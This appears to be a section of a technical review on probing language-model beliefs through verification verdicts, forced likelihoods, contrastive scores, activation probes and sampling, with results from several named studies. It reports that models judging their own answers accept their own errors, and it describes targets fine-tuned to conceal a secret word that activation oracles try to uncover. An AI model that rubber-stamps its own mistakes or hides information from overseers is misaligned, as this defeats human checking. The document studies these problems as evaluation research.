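A model might accept an answer because it has checked it, or because the answer resembles what it would have written. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Verification Mirage*, using questions about medical images from five datasets. Six models that read both images and text answered the questions, then judged their own answers in a new conversation. On average they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and they also accepted most of their right ones. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the reported averages imply that they accepted about 81% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones.

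The researchers had every model judge wrong answers from all six models, without telling it who had written them, to separate general leniency from a preference for familiar errors. A statistical model adjusted for how readily each judge accepted answers overall and how plausible each model's errors were to judges in general. After this adjustment, the odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own.

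An odds ratio compares odds, but it is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. If a judge accepts 60% of comparable wrong answers from other models, its odds of accepting one are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 would then mean that it accepts about 78% of its own wrong answers, and an odds ratio of 8.53 would mean about 93%.

This is a problem for using verdicts to detect mistakes, but less of a problem for using them to find out what the model believes. When the models answered the same questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers matched the old ones or were compatible with them. In those cases, a "correct" verdict on a wrong answer agreed with what the model would say without seeing that answer. A good measure of belief should accept a model's own errors, as long as it rejects answers the model wouldn't give.

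Other results suggest that much of the acceptance depended little on the image. Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset and type of task, then asked for a new verdict. About 66% of the mistaken acceptances and 70% of the justified ones remained. Some answers may have been equally true of the new image, but a judge that relied on the details of the original should have reversed its justified acceptances more often. In a smaller comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points more common for medical images than for general ones, so these rates probably overstate the problem for school mathematics.

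Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, looked for the same bias in text. They tested 37 models across nine datasets, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. A model read a problem and a proposed answer, reasoned about them, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. When models filtered their own solutions this way, the accepted solutions were only slightly more accurate than the unfiltered ones. Filtering helped more when the judge came from a different model family.

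The researchers then measured how similar the models' solutions were. A separate program turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers compared these lists between models. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across model families.

They repeated the analysis with the average log-probability that a judge gave to another model's text. This is closer to the measurements in the rewrite probe, but a judge may give a text high probability either because it writes similar text itself or because the text is easy for any model to predict. Llama models, for example, tend to write short, conventional solutions to which most judges give high probability, while DeepSeek models write long ones with many changes of direction.

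To remove this general predictability, Lu and colleagues subtracted from each score the average that all the judges gave to the same model's text. These invented log-probabilities per token show the effect:

| Text written by | Judge A | Judge B | Average | Judge A, adjusted | Judge B, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Llama model | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| A DeepSeek model | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

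Before the adjustment, both judges seem far closer to the Llama model. Afterwards, judge A is relatively close to the Llama model and judge B to the DeepSeek model. The judges still accepted more wrong answers when the adjusted likelihood was higher. Across families, an increase of 0.1 in log-probability per token corresponded to a rise of about 4.6 percentage points in the share of wrong answers accepted.

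The adjustment removes differences between the models that wrote the solutions but not between the judges, so a judge that assigns high likelihood to most text and also accepts most answers could produce part of the correlation. The statistical model for the medical images accounted for lenient judges. The correlation is also between averages over pairs of different models, so it doesn't show that a judge is more likely to accept a particular solution because that solution has a high likelihood.

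If the link holds for single solutions, a familiar-looking mistake would get both a high forced likelihood and a verdict of "True". An investigator who treated the two as independent evidence would be too confident.

### Hard questions and convincing mistakes

The probe is meant for questions that a model has failed, so it matters how models judge answers to hard questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models judge one another's solutions to more than 4,000 problems, and defined each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

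The models accepted correct solutions more often when the problem was easy. Their ability to reject wrong solutions was not clearly related to difficulty and depended more on which model had written the solution. Stronger models made mistakes that were harder to catch.

Some correct solutions to hard problems therefore get a "False". Zhou and colleagues examined such rejections and found cases where the judge had made a mistake when it worked through the problem. These rejections are useful to an investigator because they reveal the different answer the model reached. If the model's reasoning about the pens solution ends in 79, and it then calls 69 incorrect, the reasoning explains both the rejection and the original failure. P(True) read from the next token would also be low, but it wouldn't reveal the 79.

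The finding about strong models is another reason to carry an error consistently through a corrupted reference answer, because a single obvious slip is more like a weak model's mistake.

Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can take less work than finding it. A model can check a completed Sudoku just by looking for repeated numbers, but to check the name of a book's author, it needs the same fact it would need to answer the question. If a model accepts a factual answer and also rejects plausible wrong ones, this is therefore better evidence that it already had the information than if it accepts a Sudoku solution.

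### Choosing among several supplied answers

A model that tends to agree can accept two incompatible answers if it sees them one at a time. Showing both together forces it to compare them. Phalod's first step does this by listing all the options in the prompt, and the program then scores each one as the reply. Every option is available to copy, so copying alone doesn't favour the correct one.

Under these conditions, the option with the highest length-normalised likelihood was correct on 60.2% of the ARC-Challenge questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 53.4% for Phi-2, but only about 28% for TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model. Guessing would give about 25%, since nearly all the questions have four options. Some models therefore tend to assign a visible answer a higher likelihood when it is correct.

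The chosen option's likelihood relative to the others was a poor predictor of whether the choice was right, with an AUROC of 0.555 for Qwen2.5-7B. Length normalisation may be part of the reason. Suppose a model gives the one-token option "gravity" a probability of 0.6. It gives the first token of a five-token option 0.2 and each of the other four 0.98, because by then it is copying a phrase from the prompt. The whole phrase has a likelihood of 0.18 but a length-normalised likelihood of 0.71, so the longer option is chosen. Summing the log-probabilities avoids this error, which is consistent with the sum's better results in Phalod's data.

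Jin and colleagues propose a remedy that also ends in a choice between two answers. After a model accepts an answer about an image, it answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. In a new conversation, the model sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes. Finally, it reads the observation with both answers in random order and chooses the one the observation supports. The first answer stays accepted only if the model chooses it.

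This procedure lowered false acceptance to 39.5% on average, compared with 58.9% for the best existing method tested. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the acceptance rate for right answers and the rejection rate for wrong ones, rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%, so much of the drop in false acceptance came from rejecting more answers of both kinds. On part of PathVQA, leaving out the step that finds the difference between the answers cut balanced accuracy from 58.3% to 53.5%. Chance is 50%, so most of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones depended on having a specific alternative to test.

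For the pens question, an investigator could show the model a solution ending in 69 and one ending in 79, vary their order, and ask it to rewrite the correct one. If the model favoured 69 at the disputed token in both orders, copying alone couldn't explain it, because both numbers would be in the prompt. But the model might have worked out the answer by comparing the two solutions, even if it couldn't have produced it from the question alone.

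### What a verdict adds to a rewrite likelihood

A verdict is most useful when it conflicts with the rewrite likelihood. Suppose a model gives the correct pens solution a rewrite likelihood near 1 but a P(True) of 0.1. The likelihood alone would suggest that the model agrees with the solution, but the low P(True) suggests that it copied the solution because it was told to. When both scores are high, the investigator also needs a verdict on the corrupted solution, from a separate prompt. In each row below, the rewrite likelihood of the correct solution is high.

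| P(True), correct solution | P(True), corrupted solution | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model can tell the two apart once it sees them |
| High | High | The model accepts what it reads |
| Low | High | The model favours the wrong answer and copies the right one when told to |
| Low | Low | The model favours a third answer, or tends to reject |

The first row most strongly supports the view that the model has the right answer, but it doesn't establish belief as defined here, because the model may only have checked the arithmetic. The third row is stronger evidence about the original failure, because checking the arithmetic would push the verdicts the other way. Prompt wording can change P(True) enough to move a result to a different row, so the pattern should hold under several phrasings before an investigator relies on it.

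## Experiments that score the reference answer without showing it

Several recent training methods show the model only the question $x$ and let it write its own reasoning $z$, so it can't copy the reference answer $a$. A program then appends $a$ and reads the probability the model assigns to each of its tokens. The score is $p(a \mid x, z)$ or an average of those token probabilities.

The developers of these methods wanted to avoid using an answer checker. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model writes several responses to each question, a checker program rewards the ones with a correct final answer, and training makes those responses more probable. The checker can easily verify a short answer such as "69" but often misjudges longer ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected, of which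 38.5% were correct.

Some copying remains in this design. If the model's reasoning ends with "so Rosa has 69 pens left", the reference answer "69" will get a probability near 1 because the model repeats its own conclusion. This is much less of a problem for measuring belief than copying a supplied answer, but the score then mostly reflects which answer the reasoning reached.

### RLPR, step by step

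Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compute their reward in four steps.

1. The model answers the question, and a program splits the response into reasoning and final answer.
2. The program replaces the final answer with the reference answer and runs the model over the altered text.
3. It averages the probabilities of the reference answer's $n$ tokens:

$$r = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

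4. It scores the reference answer again without the reasoning, which gives a base score $r'$. The reward is $r - r'$, with negative values set to 0.

If "69" scores 0.9 after the model's reasoning and 0.2 without it, the reward is 0.7. The subtraction removes what the question and the reference contribute on their own, leaving what the reasoning added. This makes sense for training, but an investigator who wants to measure belief should keep $r$ and $r'$ separate. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.95 without reasoning and 0.97 with it gets a reward of only 0.02, although it already knew the answer.

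Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because a product depends too much on the least likely token. They compare the probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) with (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), where the first token's probability might differ only because the model would have used a synonym. The geometric means are 0.18 and 0.32, while the ordinary means are 0.54 and 0.55. Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.4% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require theorems, when trained with the mean, but only 33.5% with the product. Leaving out the subtraction in step 4 lowered the score much less, by 2.7 points.

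The mean's tolerance of an improbable token is a drawback when that token is the disputed one. Suppose an answer has five tokens, four with a probability of 0.99 and a disputed digit with 0.001. The geometric mean is 0.25, low enough to suggest a problem, but the ordinary mean is 0.79. A mean suits answers whose unlikely tokens are mostly matters of wording, while a product is better when one token decides whether the answer is right.

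To test the score directly, Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from a model and had people label each one correct or incorrect. They kept 50 mathematical and 50 general questions, then used AUROC to measure how well each scoring method ranked a question's correct responses above its incorrect ones. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a language model trained as a checker scored 0.69. Yu and colleagues report that the reference answer's mean probability did at least 20% better than the trained checker, and Gupta and Joshi put its AUROC at about 0.90. On mathematical questions, the rule-based checker scored 0.95 and the trained checker 0.92, which left little room for improvement.

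This is good evidence that the score distinguishes reasoning that led to the right answer from reasoning that did not. It is weaker evidence about the questions for which investigators would use a forced-reproduction probe, because Yu and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect responses. This excluded questions the model always gets wrong. On such a question, a moderately high score might mean that the model nearly gave the right answer, or only that the answer was easy to guess.

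### VeriFree and the single correct answer

A closely related method, VeriFree, uses the probability of the whole reference answer instead of a mean over its tokens. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou and colleagues train the model to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the expectation is an average over the reasoning traces it writes. This is the model's total probability of ending in exactly the reference answer, and so also the expected reward from a checker that accepts only that string. The two training methods therefore have the same goal if the question has a single correct answer string.

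The score is too low when a correct answer can be written in several ways. If a model always answers one half but writes "1/2" and "0.5" equally often, a checker that recognises both forms gives a reward of 1, and VeriFree gives 0.5. This may do little harm in training, because an equally good trace for the same question also gets 0.5 and bad traces get less. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent answers to VeriFree's references helped only slightly. But the low score is a serious problem for an investigator using it to measure how sure the model is of its answer.

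On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 33.3% to 46.9%, about the same as training with a language model as the checker (47.0%).

Part of this training raises the probability of the reference answer itself. Zhou and colleagues describe a trace that concludes there are 7 apples when the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods would train the model to write "6" after that trace as strongly as after a correct one. VeriFree weights this training by the probability the model already gives "6" after the trace, which limits the mismatch between reasoning and answer. All three methods can still raise an answer's forced likelihood without improving the reasoning that leads to it. Likelihoods may therefore be a less reliable guide to belief in a model trained on them.

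In these methods and in the rewrite probe, the place where the program attaches the answer can also affect the score. The model marks its answer with a tag that ends in an angle bracket, and the tokeniser may merge that bracket with the answer's first character. Swapping in the reference can then change the tokens before the answer, so the model is scored on a sequence it would not have written. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by ending the trace just before the bracket.

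### Where probability and log-probability part

Training on the logarithm of the probability instead of the probability itself keeps any two traces for the same question in the same order, but it changes the size of the gap between them. The gap between 0.0001 and 0.01 is negligible in probability, but in log-probability it is larger than the gap between 0.01 and 0.9.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on two models with three billion parameters. The results below are for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers. The last column gives the perplexity of the reference answer after the model's own reasoning.

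| What training rewarded | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampling | Perplexity of the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct final answer | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Probability of the reference | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Mean token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |

All four models are about equally accurate with greedy decoding, but their perplexities correspond to a typical length-normalised likelihood of about 0.12 in the first model and 0.65 in the last. The last model gives the right answers less often than the first when it samples, so the likelihood does not measure how firmly a model holds them.

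The reversal occurs because an average of logarithms heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.001 on the other half will answer correctly 45% of the time when sampled, while a model that gives it 0.4 on every question will do so 40% of the time. But the geometric mean of the first model's probabilities is 0.03, and the second's is 0.4. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that training on log-probability makes a model spread its probability over all plausible answers, so that it is rarely confident and wrong. A difference in forced likelihood between two models can therefore reflect how they were trained to spread their probability as much as what they know.

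The two rewards differ more on long answers. On mathematical proofs, Qwen2.5-3B started with an average log-probability of −1.18 per token, or a probability of about 0.31. At that average, a 200-token proof has a likelihood near 10⁻¹⁰³. One trace may make the proof a million times more likely than another, but both probability rewards are practically zero, so the model learned nothing from training on probability. Training on log-probability raised the average to −1.02.

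But that gain had little to do with reasoning. The model's traces shrank from 226 tokens to 5, and its final score matched that of a model trained to write the proof straight after the question. The traces shrank partly because, even before training, longer traces for the same question tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. This was also true for short answers, but there the traces grew back during training, while on proofs they stayed short. Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation, but suggest that a long answer may give the network enough room to reason internally.

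Letting the model reason first therefore doesn't always make the reference's score fairer. If the model has just solved the pens problem in its own way, a second full solution is an odd continuation, and the reference may score lower than it would straight after the question.

### Why a useful reward is weak evidence of belief

These studies test whether likelihood is useful for training models, which it can be without measuring belief. For training, the score mostly has to rank better reasoning above worse reasoning for the same question. Suppose two reasoning traces for one question score 0.02 and 0.06, and two traces for another question score 0.92 and 0.96. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compare each trace's score with the average of the others for the same question, so the two pairs have the same effect on training, because the scores in each differ by 0.04. If the scores were read as measures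 of belief, the first pair would suggest that the model doubts the reference answer, and the second that it accepts it.

Training can also improve a model when the score is poor. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. It therefore helps that Yu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B, whose average accuracy over seven tests rose from 35.6% to 42.3% with their score and to 38.5% with a rule-based checker. Their comparison with human labels is more direct evidence, because it tests the score itself.

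None of these methods compares the reference with what the model would otherwise have said. Three other lines of work come closer to doing so by correcting the raw likelihood.

### Scoring the reference against rival answers

A probability of 0.02 for "69" means one thing if "79" has 0.0001 and another if it has 0.6. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, use this comparison to find out which steps of a model's reasoning help. They stop the reasoning after each step, append a fixed phrase that calls for the answer, and score a set of candidate answers. The set contains the correct answer $a^+$, the answer the model finally gave, and other answers that came up along the way. With $S_k$ for the question and the reasoning up to step $k$, including the fixed phrase, the *belief margin* is

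$$M_k = \log p(a^+ \mid S_k) - \log \sum_{a \neq a^+} p(a \mid S_k),$$

where the sum runs over the wrong candidates. The margin is positive when the correct answer is more likely than all its rivals together.

Suppose a model gives 69 a probability of 0.02, 79 a probability of 0.05 and 59 a probability of 0.01 before the subtraction in the pens problem. The margin is ln(0.02/0.06), or −1.10. After the subtraction, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.10 and 0.02, and the margin is ln(0.60/0.12), or 1.61. The subtraction raised the margin by 2.71, so it moved the model towards the correct answer.

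Anything that multiplies every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, such as a low probability of answering at that point, leaves the margin between candidates unchanged. This is an advantage over a raw likelihood, but the investigator still has to check the candidates' total probability, because the margin can be just as large when the model would probably have written something else.

The margin also depends on which rival answers are listed. If the model in the example gave 84 a probability of 0.25 after the subtraction, adding it to the list would lower the margin from 1.61 to 0.48. Collecting rivals from the model's own reasoning, as Li and colleagues do, makes it less likely that a serious one is missing. But an answer's probability can still be split among different wordings, which could favour a candidate with only one natural form.

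Li and colleagues call these two sources of error readout and coverage. They prove that if a step changes the margin by more than the combined error, the model's chance of finishing with a correct answer changes in the same direction. Their training method therefore ignores changes below a threshold and judges those steps by whether the whole response was correct. But the theorem doesn't give the size of the error in a real model, so it can't show that a particular threshold is high enough.

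In training, the margin reversed the direction of the signal for about 6% of tokens. Qwen3-4B reached an overall accuracy of 88.6% on six mathematics tests with the full method, compared with 84.7% when training used only the correctness of the final answer. On a set of difficult visual puzzles, the method scored 20.7%, below an existing method's 24.9%. We can't tell from these results how often the margin was right, because the method also changed how much weight each step and token received.

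For the pens question, an investigator could compute the margin right after the question and again after the model's own reasoning, without showing the model 69. A positive margin would mean that the model assigns a higher probability to 69 than to any of the listed alternatives. This measurement comes close to the working definition of belief, but it doesn't test whether the model relies on the answer later.

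### Contrasting a factual prompt with a non-factual one

Rival answers are hard to list when the reference is a statement instead of a number. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, keep the statement fixed and change what comes before it. They score a claim $y$ once after a prompt that announces a factual statement, $z_1$, and once after a prompt that announces a non-factual one, $z_0$. The difference is the *contrastive factual evidence*:

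$$E(y) = \log p(y \mid z_1) - \log p(y \mid z_0).$$

The verdict probability shows the model a claim and asks for the label. Here the model gets the label first, and the claim is scored without appearing in the prompt. Bayes' rule connects the two directions and turns the evidence into a probability that the claim is true:

$$P(\text{true} \mid y) = \sigma\big(E(y) + \alpha\big), \qquad \alpha = \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0},$$

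where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of true and false claims one expects in advance. Srey and colleagues divide the log-likelihoods by the number of tokens and average over five pairs of prompts, so the result only approximates the probability in Bayes' rule. If a claim averages −1.2 per token after the factual prompt and −1.5 after the non-factual one, $E$ is 0.3. With equal shares of true and false claims, the probability is 0.57.

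Rare words and awkward phrasing lower both likelihoods, so much of their effect disappears in the subtraction. Srey and colleagues show that, if the errors in the two log-likelihoods have the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, and $\alpha$ is correct, the calibration error is at most

$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. For $s = 1$, the bound is 0.35 when the errors are unrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9.

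The researchers tested twelve pairs of models, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, on nearly 49,000 true and false statements in eight languages. The contrast had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 for the likelihood after the factual prompt alone and 0.603 for the likelihood after the non-factual prompt alone. True claims tended to be more likely than false ones even after a prompt that introduced them as false. A claim can have a high likelihood after either prompt because it is familiar, and the contrast removes some of this effect.

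The contrast separated true claims from false ones about as well as the verdict probability, which scored 0.694 when the researchers compared "True" with "False". Its probabilities were closer to the actual shares of true claims, with an average gap of 0.115 compared with 0.206 for the verdict. Some of that advantage is less useful than it looks, because a score that is always one half is perfectly calibrated on a balanced set but can't distinguish true claims from false ones. In Hindi and Thai, where the gap was smallest, the contrast gave most claims a probability near one half and had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.60.

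The probability also depends on $\alpha$. If nine claims in ten are false, the probability of the claim in the example drops from 0.57 to 0.13 with the same evidence. In the most unbalanced test sets, assuming equal shares of true and false claims raised the average gap to about 0.4, while using the correct shares lowered it to as little as 0.04. An investigator with a single reference solution has no obvious value for $\alpha$, and so can only use $E$ to compare that solution with others.

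Instruction tuning weakened the signal too. The AUROC was 0.736 for base models without a chat format and 0.652 for instruction-tuned models with one, which is how most people use these models. The test covered only short factual statements. An investigator could adapt it to the pens solution by announcing "a correct solution" in one prompt and "a solution with a mistake" in another, then scoring the solution after each. Most of its tokens would be equally likely under both prompts, so averaging over the whole solution could hide the effect on the disputed digit.

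A deeper problem is that the contrast measures what text the model expects after each announcement. People who write lists of false statements tend to choose well-known myths over random errors. A model that has learned this pattern could give a myth a high likelihood after the non-factual prompt because the myth often appeared in such lists in its training data. This gives the right result for a common myth, but an ordinary arithmetic slip such as "84 − 15 = 79" has not often appeared in such lists, so the contrast may fail to identify it as false.

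### Allowing for how open the next token is

Where several continuations would do, a low probability is no sign of disagreement, yet it lowers the score as much as one at a disputed digit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, correct for this with the *centred log-likelihood*. For the token $x_t$ at position $t$, where the model's distribution over the next token is $p_t$, it is

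$$\varphi_t = \log p_t(x_t) + H[p_t], \qquad H[p_t] = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v).$$

The second term is the *entropy* of the distribution, which is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads out. If the model samples its own text, $\varphi_t$ averages zero at every position.

The centred score can distinguish between tokens that have the same raw likelihood. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.1, and so a log-probability of −2.30. The first opens a sentence where ten openings are equally likely, so the entropy is 2.30 and the centred score is 0. The second is a "69" where the model gives "79" the remaining 0.9, so the entropy is 0.33 and the centred score is −1.98. The second score is lower because the model clearly prefers a different token at that point.

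Zhang and colleagues prove that, of all quantities that depend only on $p_t$, the entropy is the best one to add for separating the model's own text from other text, as measured by signal-to-noise ratio. In their experiments, the sum of the centred scores over a response distinguished solutions taken from datasets from solutions the model had written.

The paper also states that text from an outside source lowers the score at each token, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source and the model, but this holds only if the source is as unpredictable as the model. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a source that always picks the first has an average centred score of +0.28, even though it differs from the model. Text made up of the model's most likely tokens therefore scores higher than the model's own samples do on average, so the score doesn't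 always fall as the source gets further from the model.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that centring does not separate unfamiliar style from disputed content. Most tokens in the datasets' solutions had ordinary scores, and a small number of very low ones accounted for the difference. The researchers attribute these low scores to style, which shows in connecting and transitional words. If a model almost always continues with "So" and the reference has "Hence", the entropy is low and "Hence" gets a very negative score, just as a disputed digit would.

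The score tests whether a text could have come from the model. A wrong answer that the model would readily write therefore scores near zero or above, while a correct solution in somebody else's style can score far below zero. Zhang and colleagues also gave a model both the question and the answer, and asked it to write a response in its own style. The responses could look right to a human reader, but by the centred score they did not match what the model writes when it sees only the question.

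## Experiments that compare likelihood with repeated sampling

An investigator can sample many answers from a model and count them to learn what it writes when it sees only the question. This doesn't require showing the model a solution or choosing one wording to score, but it takes a lot of compute and misses rare answers. Several studies have applied both sampling and forced scoring to the same questions, and the results of the two methods differ for several reasons.

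### Knowledge as a ranking

Gekhman and colleagues wanted a measure of knowledge that would work for any score, whether it came from a model's output probabilities or from its activations. Their measure compares answers in pairs. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers to a question $q$, and $W$ the set of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method $S$ then gets

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in A} \sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q, a) > S(q, w)\big],$$

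which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This is close to an AUROC computed within a single question. When $K_q$ is 1, every correct answer scores above every wrong one. Under this definition, a model knows a fact only relative to a scoring method. It has *hidden knowledge* if a score computed from its activations ranks answers better than any score computed from its output probabilities.

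The researchers tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The questions covered spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose names are hard to guess, and each question had only one right answer. Each model generated 1,000 samples per question at a temperature of 1, plus one answer by greedy decoding. A larger model from another family compared each answer with the reference. On average, the exact reference answer was missing from the samples for 64% of the questions, and the researchers added it by hand.

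They scored every candidate by its question-only likelihood, the length-normalised version of that likelihood, P(True), and an activation probe. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. Each question was paired with a correct answer and a wrong one, both written by the model, so the probe couldn't do well just by detecting text the model would never write.

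One question shows how far the scores can diverge. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores for six answers to the question of which company produces the Volvo B58:

| Candidate | Correct | Likelihood | Length-normalised | P(True) | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
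| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

BMW clearly has the highest likelihood. P(True) is above 0.9 for four of the six answers, including two wrong ones. The probe ranks every pair correctly but gives both correct answers less than 0.5, so an investigator who used it to judge one answer at a time would reject them.

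The probe also ranked answers better than the other three scores in all twelve combinations of model and type of question. Its relative advantage over the best of them averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best of the other three, so these models were better at judging a supplied answer than at assigning it a high probability as their own reply. The definition of hidden knowledge covers every possible score based on output probabilities, but the experiment tried only three. A better prompt for P(True) might narrow the gap.

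### Answers that a thousand samples missed

For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though 1,000 samples had missed it. The figure was 7.2% when the reference's likelihood also had to be below 1%. Luck is an unlikely explanation where there were many candidates. The study's grading figures imply roughly 200 candidate answers per spouse question, so a random score would rank the reference first about once in 200 times.

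Adding reference answers that were missing from the 1,000 samples to the candidates never increased the share of questions ranked perfectly by forced likelihood. This result is almost guaranteed, because an answer missing from that many samples has a low probability, and at least one of the sampled wrong answers almost certainly has a higher one. The reference did have a higher likelihood than some of the wrong candidates, which sampling can't show for an answer that never appears.

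The two methods also performed almost identically at choosing one of the sampled answers. The table gives averages over the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent of the sampled answers | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference added | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice among the sampled answers | 44.3% |

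The similarity is expected for answers of a few words, where an answer's frequency is an estimate of its likelihood. In the last two rows, adding the reference answers that the model had never sampled raised the probe's accuracy by about 8 points, less than the roughly 21 points the probe lost by failing to choose correct answers that the model had sampled. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have guessed some of these sampled answers without knowing them.

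The never-sampled answers don't meet the working definition of belief, because the model almost never produces them unaided. They could count as beliefs under a definition that only required the model to tell them from wrong answers, which it can do. The rewrite probe would be a poor way to find them, because a model told to copy the wrong answer "BMW" would probably give it a high likelihood too.

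### Finding a hidden word with a list of candidates

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared free answers with forced scoring in activation oracles. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take the activations of another model, called the target, as input and answer questions about them in words. Here, each target had learned one of twenty secret words through fine-tuning, and gave hints about the word but never wrote it.

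In each trial, the target received a message such as "Hint me". The program took the target's activations at the last ten tokens and added them to the oracle's internal state. The oracle then answered a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" without access to anything the target had written. The experiment ran 6,000 trials for each of four oracles.

In the forced-choice version, the program appended each of the twenty words in turn as the oracle's answer, added up the log-probabilities of the word's tokens, and chose the word with the highest total. The oracle's prompt didn't include the list, so the oracle couldn't copy from it.

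| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with a free answer | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Correct with forced choice | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| Trials where none of 20 sampled answers named the word | 44% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
| Correct with forced choice in those trials | 23% | 28% | 30% | 24% |

Forced choice thus recovered the word about one time in four when sampling had missed it completely, compared with one time in twenty for guessing. If the oracle either identifies the word or guesses evenly among the twenty, it identified the word in 19–26% of the trials. The chance rate for this subset may not be exactly 5%, because accuracy varied about tenfold between words and the hard words make up more of the failures.

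Much of the gain from forced choice comes from restricting the answer to the list of twenty words. When a free answer was wrong, it almost always contained none of them. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to surface form competition, since forced choice rules out these generic replies.

The list also excludes every other noun in the language. If the activations conveyed only that the secret was a colour, the oracle couldn't name it with any confidence without the list. But if the list contained only three colours, "blue", "green" and "gold", alongside words like "chair", the oracle could get the answer right about one time in three. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the effect of excluding "secret" and "password". Scoring the secret word against several thousand nouns would help, because those two words would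 still be excluded but a vague clue would no longer be enough.

Twenty samples is also a small number. An answer with a probability of 5% will be missing from twenty samples about 36% of the time, so many of the oracle's failures may be due to chance. An answer's absence from Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples is much stronger evidence that it is hard for a model to produce.

### When the forced option differs from the written answer

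In multiple-choice tests, researchers often treat the option letter with the highest first-token probability as the model's answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether that letter matched the answer the models wrote. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 survey questions about public issues. A trained classifier identified the option chosen in each written reply.

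On the survey questions, the model's written answer differed from the answer given by its first-token probabilities up to 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and about 13% for the largest. Refusals explained only part of the difference. On MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter, the two differed 9% of the time for Mixtral and 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model, with the other models in between. That Llama 2 model scored 41.0% when graded on its written answers and 34.9% when graded on its first-token probabilities.

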